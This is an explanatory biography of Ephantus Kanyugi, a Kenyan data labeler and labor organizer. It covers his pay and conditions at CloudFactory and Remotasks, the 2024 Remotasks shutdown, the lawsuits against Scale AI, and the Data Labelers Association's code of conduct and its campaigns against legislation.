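# Ephantus Kanyugi: Kenyan data labeler and labor organizer

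## Who is Ephantus Kanyugi, and how did he start labeling data for AI?

Ephantus Kanyugi is a Kenyan data worker and labor organizer. He has labeled images for AI systems since 2018 and is vice-president of the Data Labelers Association (DLA), a membership group in Nairobi for people who do this work. The association had 1,100 members in June 2026, according to WageIndicator's *Life After Meta* (2026).

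Journalists interview Kanyugi for an insider's account of data labeling, which he gives under his own name. In *Gruelling, low-paid human work behind generative AI curtain*, a report for the news agency AFP, Rojas (2025) notes that non-disclosure agreements are common in the industry and keep many workers from speaking out. Kanyugi, then 30, is one of the report's main sources. He also appears in CBS News' *Kenyan workers with AI jobs thought they had tickets to the future*, a 60 Minutes story. His speaker biography on MEA-INDL's conference page, *Building Ethical AI from the Ground Up* (2025), also lists experience in customer support and AI operations but names no employer.

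Nearly everything on record about Kanyugi's career comes from Kanyugi himself, most of it from one long interview. Arets interviewed him in Nairobi about four months after the Data Labelers Association launched, and wrote up the visit in *Data Labelers Association speaks up for invisible workers*. The Gig Work Podcast's *Labelling the Future* is the audio version of that interview, so its summary adds a few details but is not an independent source. Rojas and CBS News quote him briefly. None of these sources cites a contract or payslip of his. The best outside checks are a colleague's account of the same employer and what the employer has published about itself.

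### What a data labeler does

Suppose a camera on a test car photographs a busy street. A labeler traces the outline of each pedestrian with a mouse, tags each shape "pedestrian", and then outlines and tags the cars, road signs and lane markings. The BBC's 2018 report *Why Big Tech pays poor Kenyans to teach self-driving cars* describes a Nairobi labeler named Brenda who traced even the sky and marked whether it was cloudy or bright. She zoomed in to get the edges right to the pixel, and a superior sent back anything below standard. On other projects, labelers only draw a box around each object, which is faster but less precise.

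The outlines serve as an answer key. During training, the model estimates the probability that each pixel in the photograph belongs to a pedestrian. At first these estimates are close to random. The training program compares them with the labeler's outline and slightly adjusts the model's internal settings to reduce the error on that image. After many rounds over a very large set of images, the model has learned the patterns of shape, color and position that go with the label, and it can mark pedestrians in images that no one has labeled. Developers usually keep some labeled images out of training to test the model.

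A model trained this way also reproduces the labelers' habits, which is one reason their work is checked closely. If they regularly skip people half hidden behind parked cars, the model will tend to skip them too.

Labelers use a similar procedure for other material, such as circling abnormalities in X-rays and MRI scans so that a model can find signs of disease. Kanyugi told Rojas that labelers also outline the wounds in photographs of dead people to train a system that writes autopsy reports. Chatbots also require people to judge whether a trained system's answers are relevant and accurate.

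### How the work reaches Nairobi

AI developers contract out most data labeling. A carmaker or chatbot company buys labeled data from a vendor, and the vendor finds the workers. Some vendors are outsourcing firms that bring people into an office for shifts. Others post the tasks on a website, where anyone who registers can take them. Muldoon, Cant and colleagues (2023) distinguish the employees of outsourcing firms from "microworkers" on digital platforms.

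Kanyugi has labeled data both for an outsourcing firm and through an online platform. His first employer, CloudFactory, is an outsourcing firm that started in Nepal in 2010 and opened a Nairobi office in 2013. In a company profile on Fuzu's *CloudFactory Job Vacancies* page, the firm listed Microsoft among its customers and said it worked for 11 of the world's top autonomous-vehicle companies. The Star's *Can Kenya attract the outsourcing jobs of the AI future?* (2025) describes its Kenyan teams training a US robotics firm's system to spot whales, so that its unmanned boats don't hit them, and helping insurers find damaged roofs. The Decoder's *Chinese AI firms build shadow workforce in Kenya* reports that Meta, Google and OpenAI generally use firms such as CloudFactory or its competitor Sama for their work in Kenya. Kanyugi also worked on Remotasks, a platform owned by the US company Scale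 AI, whose clients include OpenAI, Microsoft and the US Defense Department.

Each company in the chain takes a share of the money. CBS News reviewed documents in which OpenAI agreed to pay Sama $12.50 an hour per worker, while the workers got about $2. Sama calls its pay a fair wage for the region. Part of the difference covered Sama's other costs, such as offices, computers and supervisors, but CBS News gives no breakdown, so Sama's profit margin is unknown.

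How the last company in the chain pays workers matters as much as how much it pays. A slow or difficult batch of images costs the company money if it pays by the hour, but reduces the worker's earnings if it pays by the task. Rojas interviewed a labeler in Colombia, Oskarina Fuentes, who earns between 5 and 25 US cents a task. At 25 cents, a worker who finishes twelve tasks an hour makes $3. If the tasks get harder and she finishes four, she makes $1, and if the platform rejects the work she may make nothing. Time spent waiting for tasks or learning a new project is usually unpaid. Hourly workers avoid most of these losses but can still lose their whole income when the shifts stop.

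CloudFactory originally paid by the task and tried hourly shifts in 2015, according to *CloudFactory*, a case study from Solutions for Youth Employment (S4YE), a coalition that promotes jobs for young people. The company later offered both kinds of pay. Kanyugi describes hourly pay.

### From an economics degree to CloudFactory

Kanyugi had always liked computers, but he told Arets that he studied economics because he expected better job prospects in finance. (The podcast summary calls him a "finance graduate", which is probably a loose description of the same degree.) He graduated in 2016 and couldn't find a job. "There were very few job vacancies," he said, and he had no experience or connections in finance.

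This is unsurprising given the job market in those years. Between 500,000 and 800,000 young Kenyans were entering it annually, and more than 80 percent of the country's workers were in the informal sector, according to Mercy Corps' *Towards a Digital Workforce* (2019). In 2016, when Kanyugi was about 21, unemployment was highest among people aged 20 to 24, at 19 percent. Competition for jobs has not eased since. Citizen Digital's *About 1 million youth enter labour market yearly* reports 800,000 to 1 million annual entrants and 78,600 new formal jobs in 2024, or one formal job for every ten to thirteen newcomers.

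Unemployment rates are a worse guide than these counts. *Why Kenya's 'A' students are failing in the school of life* (Njaaga, 2026) puts youth unemployment at 11.9 percent in 2024, while CBS News gives a figure as high as 67 percent. The gap almost certainly comes from different definitions of unemployment, since a narrow one counts a graduate selling clothes by the road as employed.

Kanyugi sold clothes on the street and looked after animals for little money until a friend told him that CloudFactory was hiring. According to the podcast, this was in 2018, two years after he finished his degree. He said the job required no qualifications or experience, only a test of analytical thinking and computer skills.

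His story fits what CloudFactory had told S4YE about its recruitment. The firm targeted unemployed university graduates, and once it had a few thousand workers it found new ones mainly by word of mouth. Applicants took an online test of typing, internet navigation and basic digital literacy. Those who scored 85 percent or more got an interview, and successful candidates then trained for about three days on each new type of work. Competition was stiff by the time Kanyugi applied. In an advertisement that October for someone to run recruitment in Nairobi, CloudFactory (2018) said it often hired upwards of 100 people a month from more than 1,000 applications.

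Not every firm in the city wanted graduates. In *Data Work Under Big Tech Is A Form Of Modern Slavery*, Kalia (2026) interviewed Joan Kinyua, who started at Sama and is now the DLA's president. Kinyua said that candidates there were expected to present themselves as school leavers and risked being called "overqualified" if they mentioned a degree, so she left hers out.

### The job and what it paid

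Kanyugi found the work interesting. He worked in four-hour shifts, doing simple tasks in the morning and a harder project in the afternoon, and he moved between images, video and maps. His complaints are about the terms he worked under.

Kanyugi was a freelancer on monthly contracts. He told Arets that the company's regular employees had insurance, a pension, bonuses and maternity leave. Freelancers were paid only for the hours they worked, and anyone who fell ill or took leave "just had to hope" for a place afterwards. Kinyua, who also worked at CloudFactory, similarly describes monthly contracts with no medical cover or other benefits. She was speaking from her own time at the firm, but her account is not fully independent of his because they now run the association together.

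CloudFactory's own material supports the outline. The S4YE case study classes its workers as independent contractors. CloudFactory (2022), advertising a full-time staff post in Nairobi, offered medical cover and group life insurance, though that was some years after Kanyugi started. Most of the workforce is on the freelance side of the line. The Star counted 130 staff and 3,000 freelancers in 2025, and S4YE reports that only about 5 percent of workers went on to formal employment within the company. The legal consequences are large. Contractors fall outside Kenya's rules on minimum wages and leave, as CIPIT's *AI and the African Gig Economy*, a legal study from Strathmore University in Nairobi, explains. (The association says that CloudFactory has since begun to offer longer contracts on new projects.)

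Kanyugi says he earned around 20,000 Kenyan shillings a month (about $180, by Arets's conversion), just low enough to avoid tax. Kinyua also remembers pay being kept low enough to avoid tax, but gives the ceiling as 24,000 shillings. Travel to the office cost Kanyugi about $80 a month, or about $3.60 for each of 22 working days, which left roughly $100 for everything else.

The dollar amounts are approximate. In 2018 the BBC converted at about 100 shillings to the dollar, which makes his pay $200 and the remainder nearer $120. If he worked two shifts a day, five days a week, he earned a little over a dollar an hour before travel costs.

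Kanyugi's gross pay was ordinary by local standards. Samasource, as Sama was then called, paid about $9 a day in 2018, which also comes to about $200 over 22 days, and the BBC described that as a living wage. Kenya's minimum wage was 15,201 shillings a month in 2022, according to Fairwork (2023), a research project that rates working conditions on digital platforms. Kanyugi earned more than that, although the minimum wage did not apply to him. The commute made the job a poor one, because it took more than 40 percent of his income and left him with about 11,000 shillings.

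CloudFactory gives a more favorable account of its pay. The figures in the S4YE case study come from the company's own monitoring and date mainly from 2014 and 2015, when the Rockefeller Foundation was funding its expansion in Kenya. Workers averaged $60 a week for 10 to 20 hours of work, or about $240 a month. The study calls this a living wage and reports that workers' incomes rose by 40 to 200 percent. More than 90 percent of workers said they were happier after working there.

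This is hard to reconcile with Kanyugi's numbers. Sixty dollars for 10 to 20 hours is $3 to $6 an hour, at least three times what he seems to have made. Rates may have fallen between 2015 and 2018 as the company grew. The earlier workers also mostly worked from home by the task and had to pay for their own computers and internet, which office workers didn't. The accounts conflict more directly on travel. According to the case study, the core team at CloudFactory's offices received lunch and a travel allowance, but Kanyugi, who went to the office, says he paid for his own travel. Either the allowance had ended by 2018 or it never covered freelancers like him.

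Later figures from the company suggest that the monthly average makes the job look better than it was. By May 2019 CloudFactory had provided work to over 12,000 people worldwide and paid more than $8 million in wages, according to CIO's *CloudFactory expands mission in Kenya* (2019). That is about $670 per person in total, less than three months' income at $240 a month. Many of those people were in Nepal, and some had only just started, so the average is a poor guide to what any one worker in Nairobi earned. But it does suggest that most people worked for CloudFactory only briefly or as a sideline.

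Even so, the income gains are plausible. Someone who had been selling clothes on the street could easily have doubled his earnings at CloudFactory and still had very little left after bus fare. In 2020 Kanyugi signed up for Remotasks, where he could work from home and the pay was at first far better, and he soon quit the office job.

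## What was his work on Remotasks like, and how did it end?

Scale AI owned Remotasks but ran it as a separate platform. The company's public statement *Scale and Remotasks* (2023) gives customer confidentiality as the reason. Labelers often had little idea what their tasks were for. *The Secret Life of Data Labelers*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, lists secrecy about the purpose of the work among the frustrations of labelers on Remotasks and similar services.

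### From sign-up to payday

Kanyugi signed up for Remotasks online and agreed to its terms. He believes he was among its earliest Kenyan users. Users took qualification exams and training, then chose from the available tasks, which included labeling media, writing copy and training AI models. The supply of tasks rose and fell with demand from Scale AI's customers.

Finished tasks went to review, and Remotasks paid only for those that passed. NTV Kenya's *Remotasks users in Kenya unable to access online gig site* (2024) quotes the payment rules from the Remotasks website. The platform paid on Thursdays through PayPal, and users had to have a valid PayPal address on their account before Monday began (midnight UTC, or 3 a.m. in Nairobi).

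Remotasks' terms allowed it to withhold payment, remove people from projects or deactivate their accounts for work it deemed inaccurate, according to reporting excerpted in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Philippines*. Mophat Okinyi, a former Remotasks worker in Nairobi who now campaigns for data workers, collected colleagues' testimony after the platform closed. Their complaints included bias in the AI systems that judged the quality of their work, according to *Impact of Remotasks' Closure on Kenyan Workers* (Okinyi, 2024).

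### From $10 an hour to $2 for three hours

Kanyugi told Arets that he made $10 to $20 an hour on Remotasks at first. He worked eight hours at CloudFactory and then another eight at home for Remotasks. At those rates, he could match his monthly CloudFactory pay of about $180 in two or three evenings. After he quit CloudFactory, he worked 16 hours a day on Remotasks.

Kinyua also remembers good pay in the early days, and told Kalia that single tasks paid $30 to $40. She had no laptop or Wi-Fi at home, so in the evenings she pretended to leave CloudFactory and hid in the washroom until it was safe to log in to Remotasks. CloudFactory eventually found out and fired her for doing the same kind of work for another organization.

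Kanyugi says pay per project fell as more people joined, while the tasks became more complicated. He ended up working three hours for $2, or about $0.67 an hour. At that rate, a 16-hour day comes to less than $11, roughly what he had once made in an hour. It is also close to what CloudFactory had paid him after bus fare, but he now needed his own computer and internet connection. Kinyua describes a similar decline, to a fraction of a dollar for a task that took five hours.

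Several smaller changes could together cause a fall this steep, because their effects multiply under per-task pay. For example, if the price of a task drops to a quarter of what it was, each task takes three times as long, and reviewers reject one in five, a worker who used to make $10 an hour now makes $0.67. These numbers are only an illustration, since no published record separates the causes in Kanyugi's case. But he reports all three kinds of change, and his point about new workers fits how the platform found labor. An outsourcing firm's owner, quoted in the Philippine reporting, said that Remotasks auctioned work globally and set off a "race to the bottom" in wages.

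Other figures for the platform's pay differ even more. Rojas's AFP report, as carried by CTV News, says Remotasks pays around one US cent for tasks that can take hours. Scale AI told AFP that its hourly rates equal or exceed the minimum wage in the countries where it operates. *The Secret Life of Data Labelers* gives a range for labeling services generally, from $1 an hour in Kenya to $25 or more in the United States.

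These numbers measure different things. Kanyugi is recalling what he earned for three hours at his computer, and he may have picked a bad stretch. AFP gives the pay per task, but not how long such tasks took on average or how common they were. It also uses the present tense, although its report appeared in October 2025, more than a year and a half after Remotasks left Kenya. Scale AI gives an hourly rate but pays by the task, so calculating the rate requires a figure for how long a task takes. If that figure is an estimate and the calculation leaves out rejected work, the official rate can be well above what a worker actually makes per hour.

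Kanyugi's figure of $0.67 an hour is about 14 percent below Kenya's 2022 minimum wage. That minimum was 15,201 shillings a month, or about $0.78 an hour, assuming 22 eight-hour days and the exchange rate Arets used. A longer standard working week would close the gap, so his figure is weak evidence against Scale AI's claim. One cent for several hours of work would contradict the claim outright if such tasks were typical. Settling the matter would require account records of time worked, tasks rejected and money received.

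Scale AI said in a 2023 statement that it reviews pay every quarter, taking account of local rent, healthcare and transport, and that it partners with the Global Living Wage Coalition. It also cited an anonymous survey of more than 5,000 Remotasks workers, in which nearly 75 percent rated their experience at least four out of five. The company gave no separate result for Kenya, and people who had already lost their accounts or given up were less likely to answer.

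### Rejected batches, webcams and disturbing images

Kanyugi said the company could refuse to pay for a whole job if he labeled one image badly or took too long. He gave Arets an example from a different kind of task. A client offered him £10 for 12 photos or videos of children smiling and playing, then called one "no good" and paid nothing. (Elsewhere, Arets's account gives the number as 10.) Kanyugi later concluded that the client had exploited the workers and violated the children's privacy. The interview does not identify the client or make clear whether the job came through Remotasks.

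An all-or-nothing rule is harsh even on careful workers. Kinyua says that platforms in Kenya demand accuracy of 98 percent or more. If errors fall at random, someone who gets each image right 98 percent of the time would complete only about 78 percent of 12-image batches without a mistake and would go unpaid for the rest.

Kanyugi also had to keep his webcam on while he worked, and tracking software monitored his computer. He told Arets he had no idea whether the company stored the images or what happened to them.

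Workers elsewhere have made related complaints about Scale AI. A 2024 California lawsuit alleged that Scale AI's software took periodic screenshots of workers' computers and that the company docked pay when tasks ran over its time estimates. In October 2026 the privacy group noyb filed five complaints in Europe about Outlier, Scale AI's sister platform (Euronews, *Why should Big Tech know what you're working on?*, 2026). Scale AI rejected the allegations the next day, saying that it disclosed its practices and that contributors agreed to them (Popular AI, *The people training AI say they're being surveilled*, 2026). No regulator had found wrongdoing when the Popular AI article appeared in November.

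These cases make Kanyugi's description more believable, but they concern other workers and, in Europe, another platform. Scale AI could also point out that he accepted the Remotasks terms when he signed up, but that wouldn't answer his question about the webcam footage.

His most serious complaint is about the images he had to view. He told Arets that some projects contained nude images or pictures of dead people. He told AFP that he spent whole days looking at corpses and crime scenes, and said, "Mental health support was not provided." The AFP report does not name the platform or the client behind the autopsy project. Arets includes the disturbing images in his account of Kanyugi's platform work, so Remotasks is the likely source, though neither article says so directly.

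Scale AI acknowledged to AFP that some of its work involves sensitive content, but said it always warns workers in advance, lets them stop a task at any time, and offers mental-health resources and an anonymous support hotline. The right to stop is less useful to workers paid per task, who earn nothing for a task they abandon. Faustine, another worker, whose testimony is in Okinyi's collection, also describes a lack of support for people reviewing graphic material, but her account and Kanyugi's can't show how many workers had help or knew about it.

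### Accounts closed before payday

CBS broadcast the 60 Minutes story *Training AI takes heavy toll on Kenyans working for $2 an hour* on 24 November 2024. Kanyugi appeared with Kinyua, Joy Minayo, Michael Geoffrey Asia and Duncan Koech, all of whom had worked on Remotasks. He said that a day before payday, "they close the account and say that you violated a policy." In Rev's transcript, *Training AI Takes a Heavy Toll on Kenyans*, the interviewer asks whether the company paid for the work already done, and Kanyugi answers, "They don't." Another worker agrees that this was almost common and says there was no way to complain.

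Kinyua lost her own account around her daughter's birthday. She told Kalia that the platform cited community guidelines she hadn't known about and that nobody answered her emails when she appealed. In a 2023 statement, Scale AI promised round-the-clock support teams and a hotline for anonymous reports. Both may be true, because a company can have support teams that don't reverse decisions or even reply to appeals.

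The company told CBS News that any work done "in line with our community guidelines was paid out." That statement covers only work that followed the guidelines, so it is consistent with Kanyugi's claim that people lost money when the company accused them of breaking a policy. The two sides disagree about whether the accusations were true, and neither has produced case records.

Closing many accounts the day before payday, as Kanyugi describes, looks suspicious, but it could also happen if the platform checked for fraud just before releasing the week's money. Even then, a worker whose account was wrongly flagged would lose the week's earnings and, without a working appeal, would have little chance of getting them back.

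### The March 2024 shutdown

According to Okinyi, the payment service AirTM emailed some workers in December 2023, months before Remotasks left, to say it was investigating money earned through the platform, and they found they couldn't withdraw it. AirTM later froze accounts over claims that people had obtained the funds improperly, and returned the money to Remotasks.

There was little public sign that Remotasks was about to leave Kenya. On 13 February 2024, Nairobi News published Onyando (2024), *5 foolproof guides to registering for a Kenyan Remotasks account*. Less than four weeks later, Remotasks shut down in the country. In its closing email, quoted by Wanga (2024) in *Popular online gig site Remotasks ceases Kenyan operations*, the company gave no specific reason for the closure, which took effect on 8 March. It told users that they had been removed from their projects and would "receive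 payments associated with your work completed". Okinyi dates the closure of accounts to 9 March.

Scale AI's explanations have varied. Jon Gold, summarizing an investigation by the news site Rest of World, writes that a company spokesperson attributed the closure to "enhanced security protocols" and the poor communication to an administrative error. Many workers had learned of the closure only when they tried to log in. In 2025 the company told AFP that it had reduced its presence in Kenya, but that it had closed labelers' accounts for breaking internal rules and paid for all completed tasks. Rule-breaking could explain individual account closures, but it is a poor explanation for an email announcing that the service was ending in a whole location.

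There is only thin evidence that the shutdown was retaliation, though CBS News notes that it came as workers began to complain publicly. Remotasks also cut off Nigeria and Pakistan that month and blocked new sign-ups in countries including Thailand, India, Poland and Vietnam. Complaints in Kenya may have played a part, but they can hardly explain all of these restrictions.

The workers Okinyi interviewed say they never got their money. One of them, Chris, could no longer afford his rent and moved in with a friend. Another, Victor, could not pay his sick child's medical bills. Kanyugi has not said publicly how much he lost. That July, young people at a college opening in Nakuru County pressed President William Ruto about the closure. He said Kenya was negotiating for the platform's return, according to Kenyans.co.ke's *Ruto Reveals Negotiations With Online Work Platform Remotasks to Restore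 Services* (2024).

### Legal action

The case against Scale AI that has progressed furthest is in California. Steve McKinney, a former worker, sued in December 2024, alleging that the company underpaid its workers and misclassified them as independent contractors, as Bloomberg Law's *AI Trainers Get Little Time to Create Safety Data, Suit Says* (2024) reported. California law presumes that a worker is an employee unless the company proves otherwise. Scale AI disputed the claims but agreed to pay $12.5 million, and the court has given preliminary approval, according to a summary by the law firm King & Siegel, *Scale AI Pays $12.5 Million Over Claims It Built Its AI Pipeline*. There was no sign of final approval by early December 2026. The settlement covers people who did the work while living in California, so Kanyugi and his Kenyan colleagues get nothing from it.

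The status of the other American cases is less clear. *Schuster v. Scale AI*, a federal suit described in Epstein Becker Green's *Tasked with Troubling Content*, concerns psychological harm from disturbing material. Chloe Agape, a former worker, filed another wage suit on 9 May 2025. The US Department of Labor dropped its investigation of Scale AI the same day, according to Gazetteer SF's *Scale AI gets hit with another labor lawsuit on the same day*.

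In Kenya, the Data Labelers Association told AFP in October 2025 that it was considering legal action against Remotasks over the sudden closure and unpaid earnings. No such case had been publicly reported by early December 2026, though the press could easily have missed a small claim. The lawsuit by about 200 Kenyan workers featured in the same 60 Minutes story is against Sama and Meta, not Remotasks.

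## How did he become an organizer, and what has the association done?

Kanyugi told Arets that he was too involved in his work on Remotasks to recognize the exploitation. He says his view changed when he met Berhan Taye, a Stanford researcher who was studying the harmful effects of AI development and wanted to know how data workers were treated. Together they concluded that the conditions were "a violation of our human rights". He gives no date for the meeting. At the end of 2023 he and nine other data workers formed a collective.

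Joan Kinyua gave Kalia a similar account. She was a research assistant on a study of data workers and had 50 to 100 people to interview. At first she and her friends wanted an institution that would teach new skills, because labeling experience counted for little with other employers. The head of the research thought the problem was bigger than that and encouraged them to form a body that could speak for workers. Kinyua doesn't name this person, but it was probably Taye.

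The collective already existed when Remotasks left Kenya in March 2024, so the shutdown can't have started it. Kinyua says the group spent all of 2024 talking to workers, when public discussion of gig work in Kenya was mostly about ride-hailing drivers.

In August 2024, members of the group attended a workshop in Nairobi with content moderators from Essen, Germany, who check social media posts against a platform's rules. The Essen workers had a works council, an elected employee body with a legal right to negotiate with management over issues such as working hours and safety. They had won breaks away from the screen and special glasses to reduce eye strain. Kinyua writes in *Organizing Across Borders* that this persuaded the Kenyans to give their group a legal form. In *Human Capital*, a 2026 interview for the AI Now Institute, Kinyua credits the German council with the association's start,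 whereas Kanyugi credits Taye. Both accounts can be right, since the research began the conversation and the workshop came when the group was deciding what form to take.

The founders formalized the association at the end of 2024. By then, Kanyugi, Kinyua and Michael Geoffrey Asia had spoken on 60 Minutes. The founders launched the association publicly on 13 February 2025.

### An association instead of a union

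The ten had wanted to form a trade union, but Kanyugi told Arets that this "proved difficult in Kenya". He didn't say why, though Kenyan labor law may partly explain it.

Kenya's constitution gives every worker the right to join a union and every union the right to bargain collectively. Under the Labour Relations Act, organizers need a certificate from the registrar before they can recruit, and the registrar can refuse to register a union if an existing one already represents the same workers. An employer has to recognize a union only if a simple majority of eligible employees have joined. A recognized union can negotiate a collective agreement, which becomes enforceable once the labor court registers it.

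These rules depend on an employer having a countable staff. On paper, Kanyugi was a freelancer at CloudFactory and a registered user at Remotasks, not an employee of either. Contracts were another obstacle. Kinyua told Kalia that workers sign non-disclosure agreements that expressly bar them from unions. Such a clause seems to conflict with the constitution, but a worker on a monthly contract is unlikely to challenge it in court.

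An association avoids most of this. It can admit freelancers and employees of any company, train them, lobby for them and help them sue. But it can't force a company to negotiate, and under the Act only a union can sign a collective agreement. Computer Weekly reported at the launch that the association would seek collective agreements with the intermediaries that supply labeled data to big tech companies. To sign one, it would have to become a union or work through one, such as the African Content Moderators Union, with which it already cooperates. There is no sign of such an agreement so far.

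### Kanyugi's part in it

Kanyugi has been vice-president since the launch, with Kinyua as president and Asia as secretary. By November 2025 he was also programs manager, according to MEA-INDL, and in June 2026 WageIndicator called him "Vice President & Programs Lead". Programs manager and programs lead are probably the same job. No published job description exists, but the association's programs include training, mental-health workshops and civic education, and he helped oversee its pay survey with WageIndicator.

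Kinyua and Asia do more of the political work. Kinyua represented the association in opposing a bill in parliament, and Asia did so at a Nairobi press briefing during the 2026 International Labour Conference. Kanyugi has mostly explained the work to journalists and researchers. When Kinyua could not attend MEA-INDL's conference on digital labor on 25 and 26 November 2025, he spoke in her place. The organizers had announced her talk as covering the hidden labor behind AI and how Kenyan labelers had organized, but his talk may have differed.

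In April 2026 Kinyua told Kalia that everyone in the association "besides the three of us" was still labeling data. She apparently meant herself, Asia and Kanyugi, which would mean he had stopped labeling data by then. The association also had other founders. Kanyugi counts ten people in the original collective, and an October 2026 event notice, ISOC LIVE's *Confronting the politics of research and journalism on data work and AI* (2026), lists Dorcus Maundu as a co-founder.

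### Recruiting in secret

Kanyugi told Arets that all the founders had been trainers. They had taught thousands of new labelers and still had their contact details, an advantage in a trade where colleagues may never meet. Kinyua, for example, had known Asia for years before she first saw his face, in 2024. The founders also found people through workers' groups on WhatsApp, Telegram and Signal, but they kept organizing conversations offline because they couldn't tell who else was in an online group.

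Kanyugi says most members hide their membership because they fear reprisals from the platforms. One member told Computer Weekly that her employer dismissed her after she spoke up for others. The association doesn't disclose who its members are, and Kinyua credits this with preventing direct retaliation.

However, an association that can't name its members would struggle to win recognition as a union, even at a company where most of the workers had joined. A union seeking recognition has to prove its majority, usually with forms that employees sign and the employer sees.

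The association gained 339 members in its first week and had about 800 within four months. Rojas also gave a figure of 800 in October 2025, and WageIndicator gave 1,100 in June 2026. Unless the October figure was out of date, growth was much slower after the first few months. According to 404 Media's *'AI Is African Intelligence'*, the association held one of its largest events in February 2026 at the Nairobi Arboretum, partly to sign up new members. All the totals come from the association, and outsiders can't check them because the membership list is secret.

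Kanyugi also gave WageIndicator a far larger number, saying that "in a span of six months, we met and trained around 30,000 workers". That is about 165 people a day, and ten times the number of freelancers CloudFactory had in Kenya in 2025. Online sessions or large public events might explain it, but he gave no breakdown, and readers can't rely on the figure without one.

### Money and allies

Four months after the launch, Kanyugi told Arets that the founders had paid for everything themselves. But Kinyua writes that three organizations helped pay for the launch: the DAIR Institute, which studies the harms of AI; Turkopticon, which works with labelers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk; and the AI Now Institute. Kanyugi may have meant only the running costs.

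Siasa Place, a Kenyan civic group, mentored the association's founders and got them into meetings about tech workers. The lawyer Mercy Mutemi taught them about their rights. The Data Workers' Inquiry, a project in which data workers research their own workplaces, helped plan the launch and supplied the equipment to broadcast it online.

Kinyua later wrote that the founders had underestimated how much money and staff they would need after the launch. In 2026 they still had no funding to hire mental-health practitioners, although counseling had been a main goal from the start.

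### The code of conduct and the model contract

New laws take time, so the association began with a code of conduct for employers. Kanyugi told Arets in mid-2025 that it was drafting the code with the labor and IT ministries and a Kenyan human rights organization, among others. Rojas reported that the association planned to unveil the code that October. By November, Kinyua's conference biography said she had helped develop "Kenya's first Model Contract and Voluntary Code of Conduct".

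Neither text appears to have been public by early December 2026, and no company is known to have signed. Their contents are known only from descriptions, most of which predate the code's planned release.

The code's pay clause is the best documented. *Establishing Decent Pay Standards for dataworkers*, which Arets presented at the association's July 2025 stakeholder event, summarizes the pay section of a discussion paper. Under that section, companies should pay on time and for all the time a task requires, cover the worker's costs, allow for exchange rates and platform fees, and reward expertise. Such a rule would have changed Kanyugi's situation on Remotasks, where he said one bad image could cost him the pay for a whole job. Rojas reports that the code would guarantee "equitable pay", but no description of it gives a minimum rate.

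The code calls for sick leave and maternity leave. An outsourcing firm could grant both fairly easily, because it already schedules shifts and gives some staff such leave. Sick leave is harder to define on a microtask platform, where nobody has set hours to miss. The platform would have to pay something based on past earnings.

The right to take breaks is similar to what the Essen moderators had won. It would help hourly workers more than those paid by the task, who lose money when they stop.

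The code also promises psychological support for workers exposed to harmful content. SUPERRR Lab's *Data workers demand safe and fair conditions*, a joint statement by Kenyan and German data workers, probably from the August 2024 workshop, sets out this demand most fully. It calls for 24-hour access to independent clinicians, an assessment before workers start the job, and continued support after they leave. The statement shows what the association's members wanted, but the code may require less.

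Freedom of association may matter most to the organizers. If companies stopped using non-disclosure agreements to keep workers out of unions, members would have less reason to hide.

A voluntary code binds only those who adopt it, and it may be hard to enforce even against them. The model contract could do more, because its terms would be legally binding on any company that used it to hire someone.

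The government has since proposed similar rules. A draft AI policy, open for public comment until 4 August 2026, calls for written contracts, psychosocial support and a pay benchmark for data annotators, according to ITWeb Africa's *Kenya sets standards for AI workers*. The association had been in touch with the ICT ministry since its launch and may have influenced the draft, though content moderators had been complaining publicly and suing for years before that.

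### Longer contracts at CloudFactory

The clearest change at any company has been at CloudFactory, Kanyugi's first employer. He told Arets in 2025 that it was "already willing" to offer longer contracts, better pay and travel expenses. In June 2026 WageIndicator reported that the firm was offering three- and six-month contracts on new projects. This is an improvement, since Kanyugi had worked there from month to month, but a six-month contract can still come without medical cover or paid leave. There has been no report that CloudFactory has also raised pay or covered travel expenses.

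WageIndicator presents the contracts as a sign that the association's work is having an effect. The timing is consistent with this, and Kanyugi's remark suggests that the two sides had talked. CloudFactory also had little need to offer longer contracts to attract workers, who were plentiful after Meta ended its contract with Sama and more than 1,000 people lost their jobs. But clients may have ordered longer projects, or the lawsuits against its competitor may have worried the company. WageIndicator is also not neutral, since it was the association's partner in the pay survey. CloudFactory has not publicly explained the longer contracts, so the association's influence is plausible but unproven.

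### The Business Laws (Amendment) Bill

The association's main legislative fight is over a bill that Senator Aaron Cheruiyot, the Senate majority leader, introduced to make Kenya more attractive to investors. Most of the original text, in Mzalendo's *The Business Laws (Amendment) Bill, 2024* (2024), has nothing to do with data work. But Clause 10 would extend the legal definition of "employee" to people who work remotely or on site "within a business process outsourcing arrangement". Clause 11 would require the outsourcing firm to provide these workers' tools and make it liable for any claim about their contracts. The firm could not defend itself by arguing that someone else benefited from the work.

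Opponents fear that this would free the firm's clients from liability. The bill came two months after the Court of Appeal ruled that more than 180 content moderators could sue Meta in Kenya, Kenyans.co.ke noted. Tech workers who challenged the bill argued that it makes only the outsourcing firm liable, even if the tech company supplies the tools and manages the work (Wanjiku, 2025, *Senate resists court challenge to tech firms’ immunity law*). Cheruiyot replied that Kenyan labor laws would still apply, The Standard reported in *Fury erupts over Bill silencing tech workers' rights*.

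Only the Senate had passed the bill, on 7 August 2025, when Kinyua said in *Human Capital* that it had passed and that Big Tech could no longer be sued in Kenya. The bill's original text does not ban suing a client outright, but courts could read a rule that makes one company responsible as releasing the other. The same clauses could also help some workers. A CloudFactory freelancer in Kanyugi's old position would have a stronger argument that they are an employee with a right to the minimum wage and paid leave. This may be why some labor leaders now want to amend the clauses and keep the rest of the bill.

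Five days after the Senate vote, Kinyua, Mutemi and Naftali Wambalo, a content moderators' representative, held a press conference against the bill, as shown in Nation's *Kenyan draft law sparks outrage for shielding tech companies from lawsuits*. The following month, Kenya's main union federation asked the Senate to recall the bill, citing tech workers' alarm, according to The Star's *Atwoli calls for Senate review of Business Laws Amendment Bill* (2025).

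Justice Bahati Mwamuye dismissed the court challenge in June 2026 because the bill was not yet law. Oversight Lab and 35 other petitioners had brought the case, Kinyanjui reported in *High Court rules Business Laws (Amendment) Bill challenge is premature*. On 8 July, Kipruto (2026) reported in *How a new bill could deny gig workers employee protections* that the bill was at second reading in the National Assembly, with debate due to resume on 28 July. It still needed the Assembly's approval and the president's signature.

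### The June 2026 labor conference

The association had more success abroad, where it was a small part of a large campaign. While the International Labour Conference was meeting in Geneva, it joined five other groups, including groups of drivers, home-based workers and content moderators, at a press briefing in Nairobi. They wanted a binding treaty providing for safe working conditions, rules for automated management and protection against unjustified account closures, according to The Standard's *Kenyan platform workers demand protection against exploitation* (2026). Asia spoke for the association and called for wages, protections and "ethical safeguards" for the people who make AI possible.

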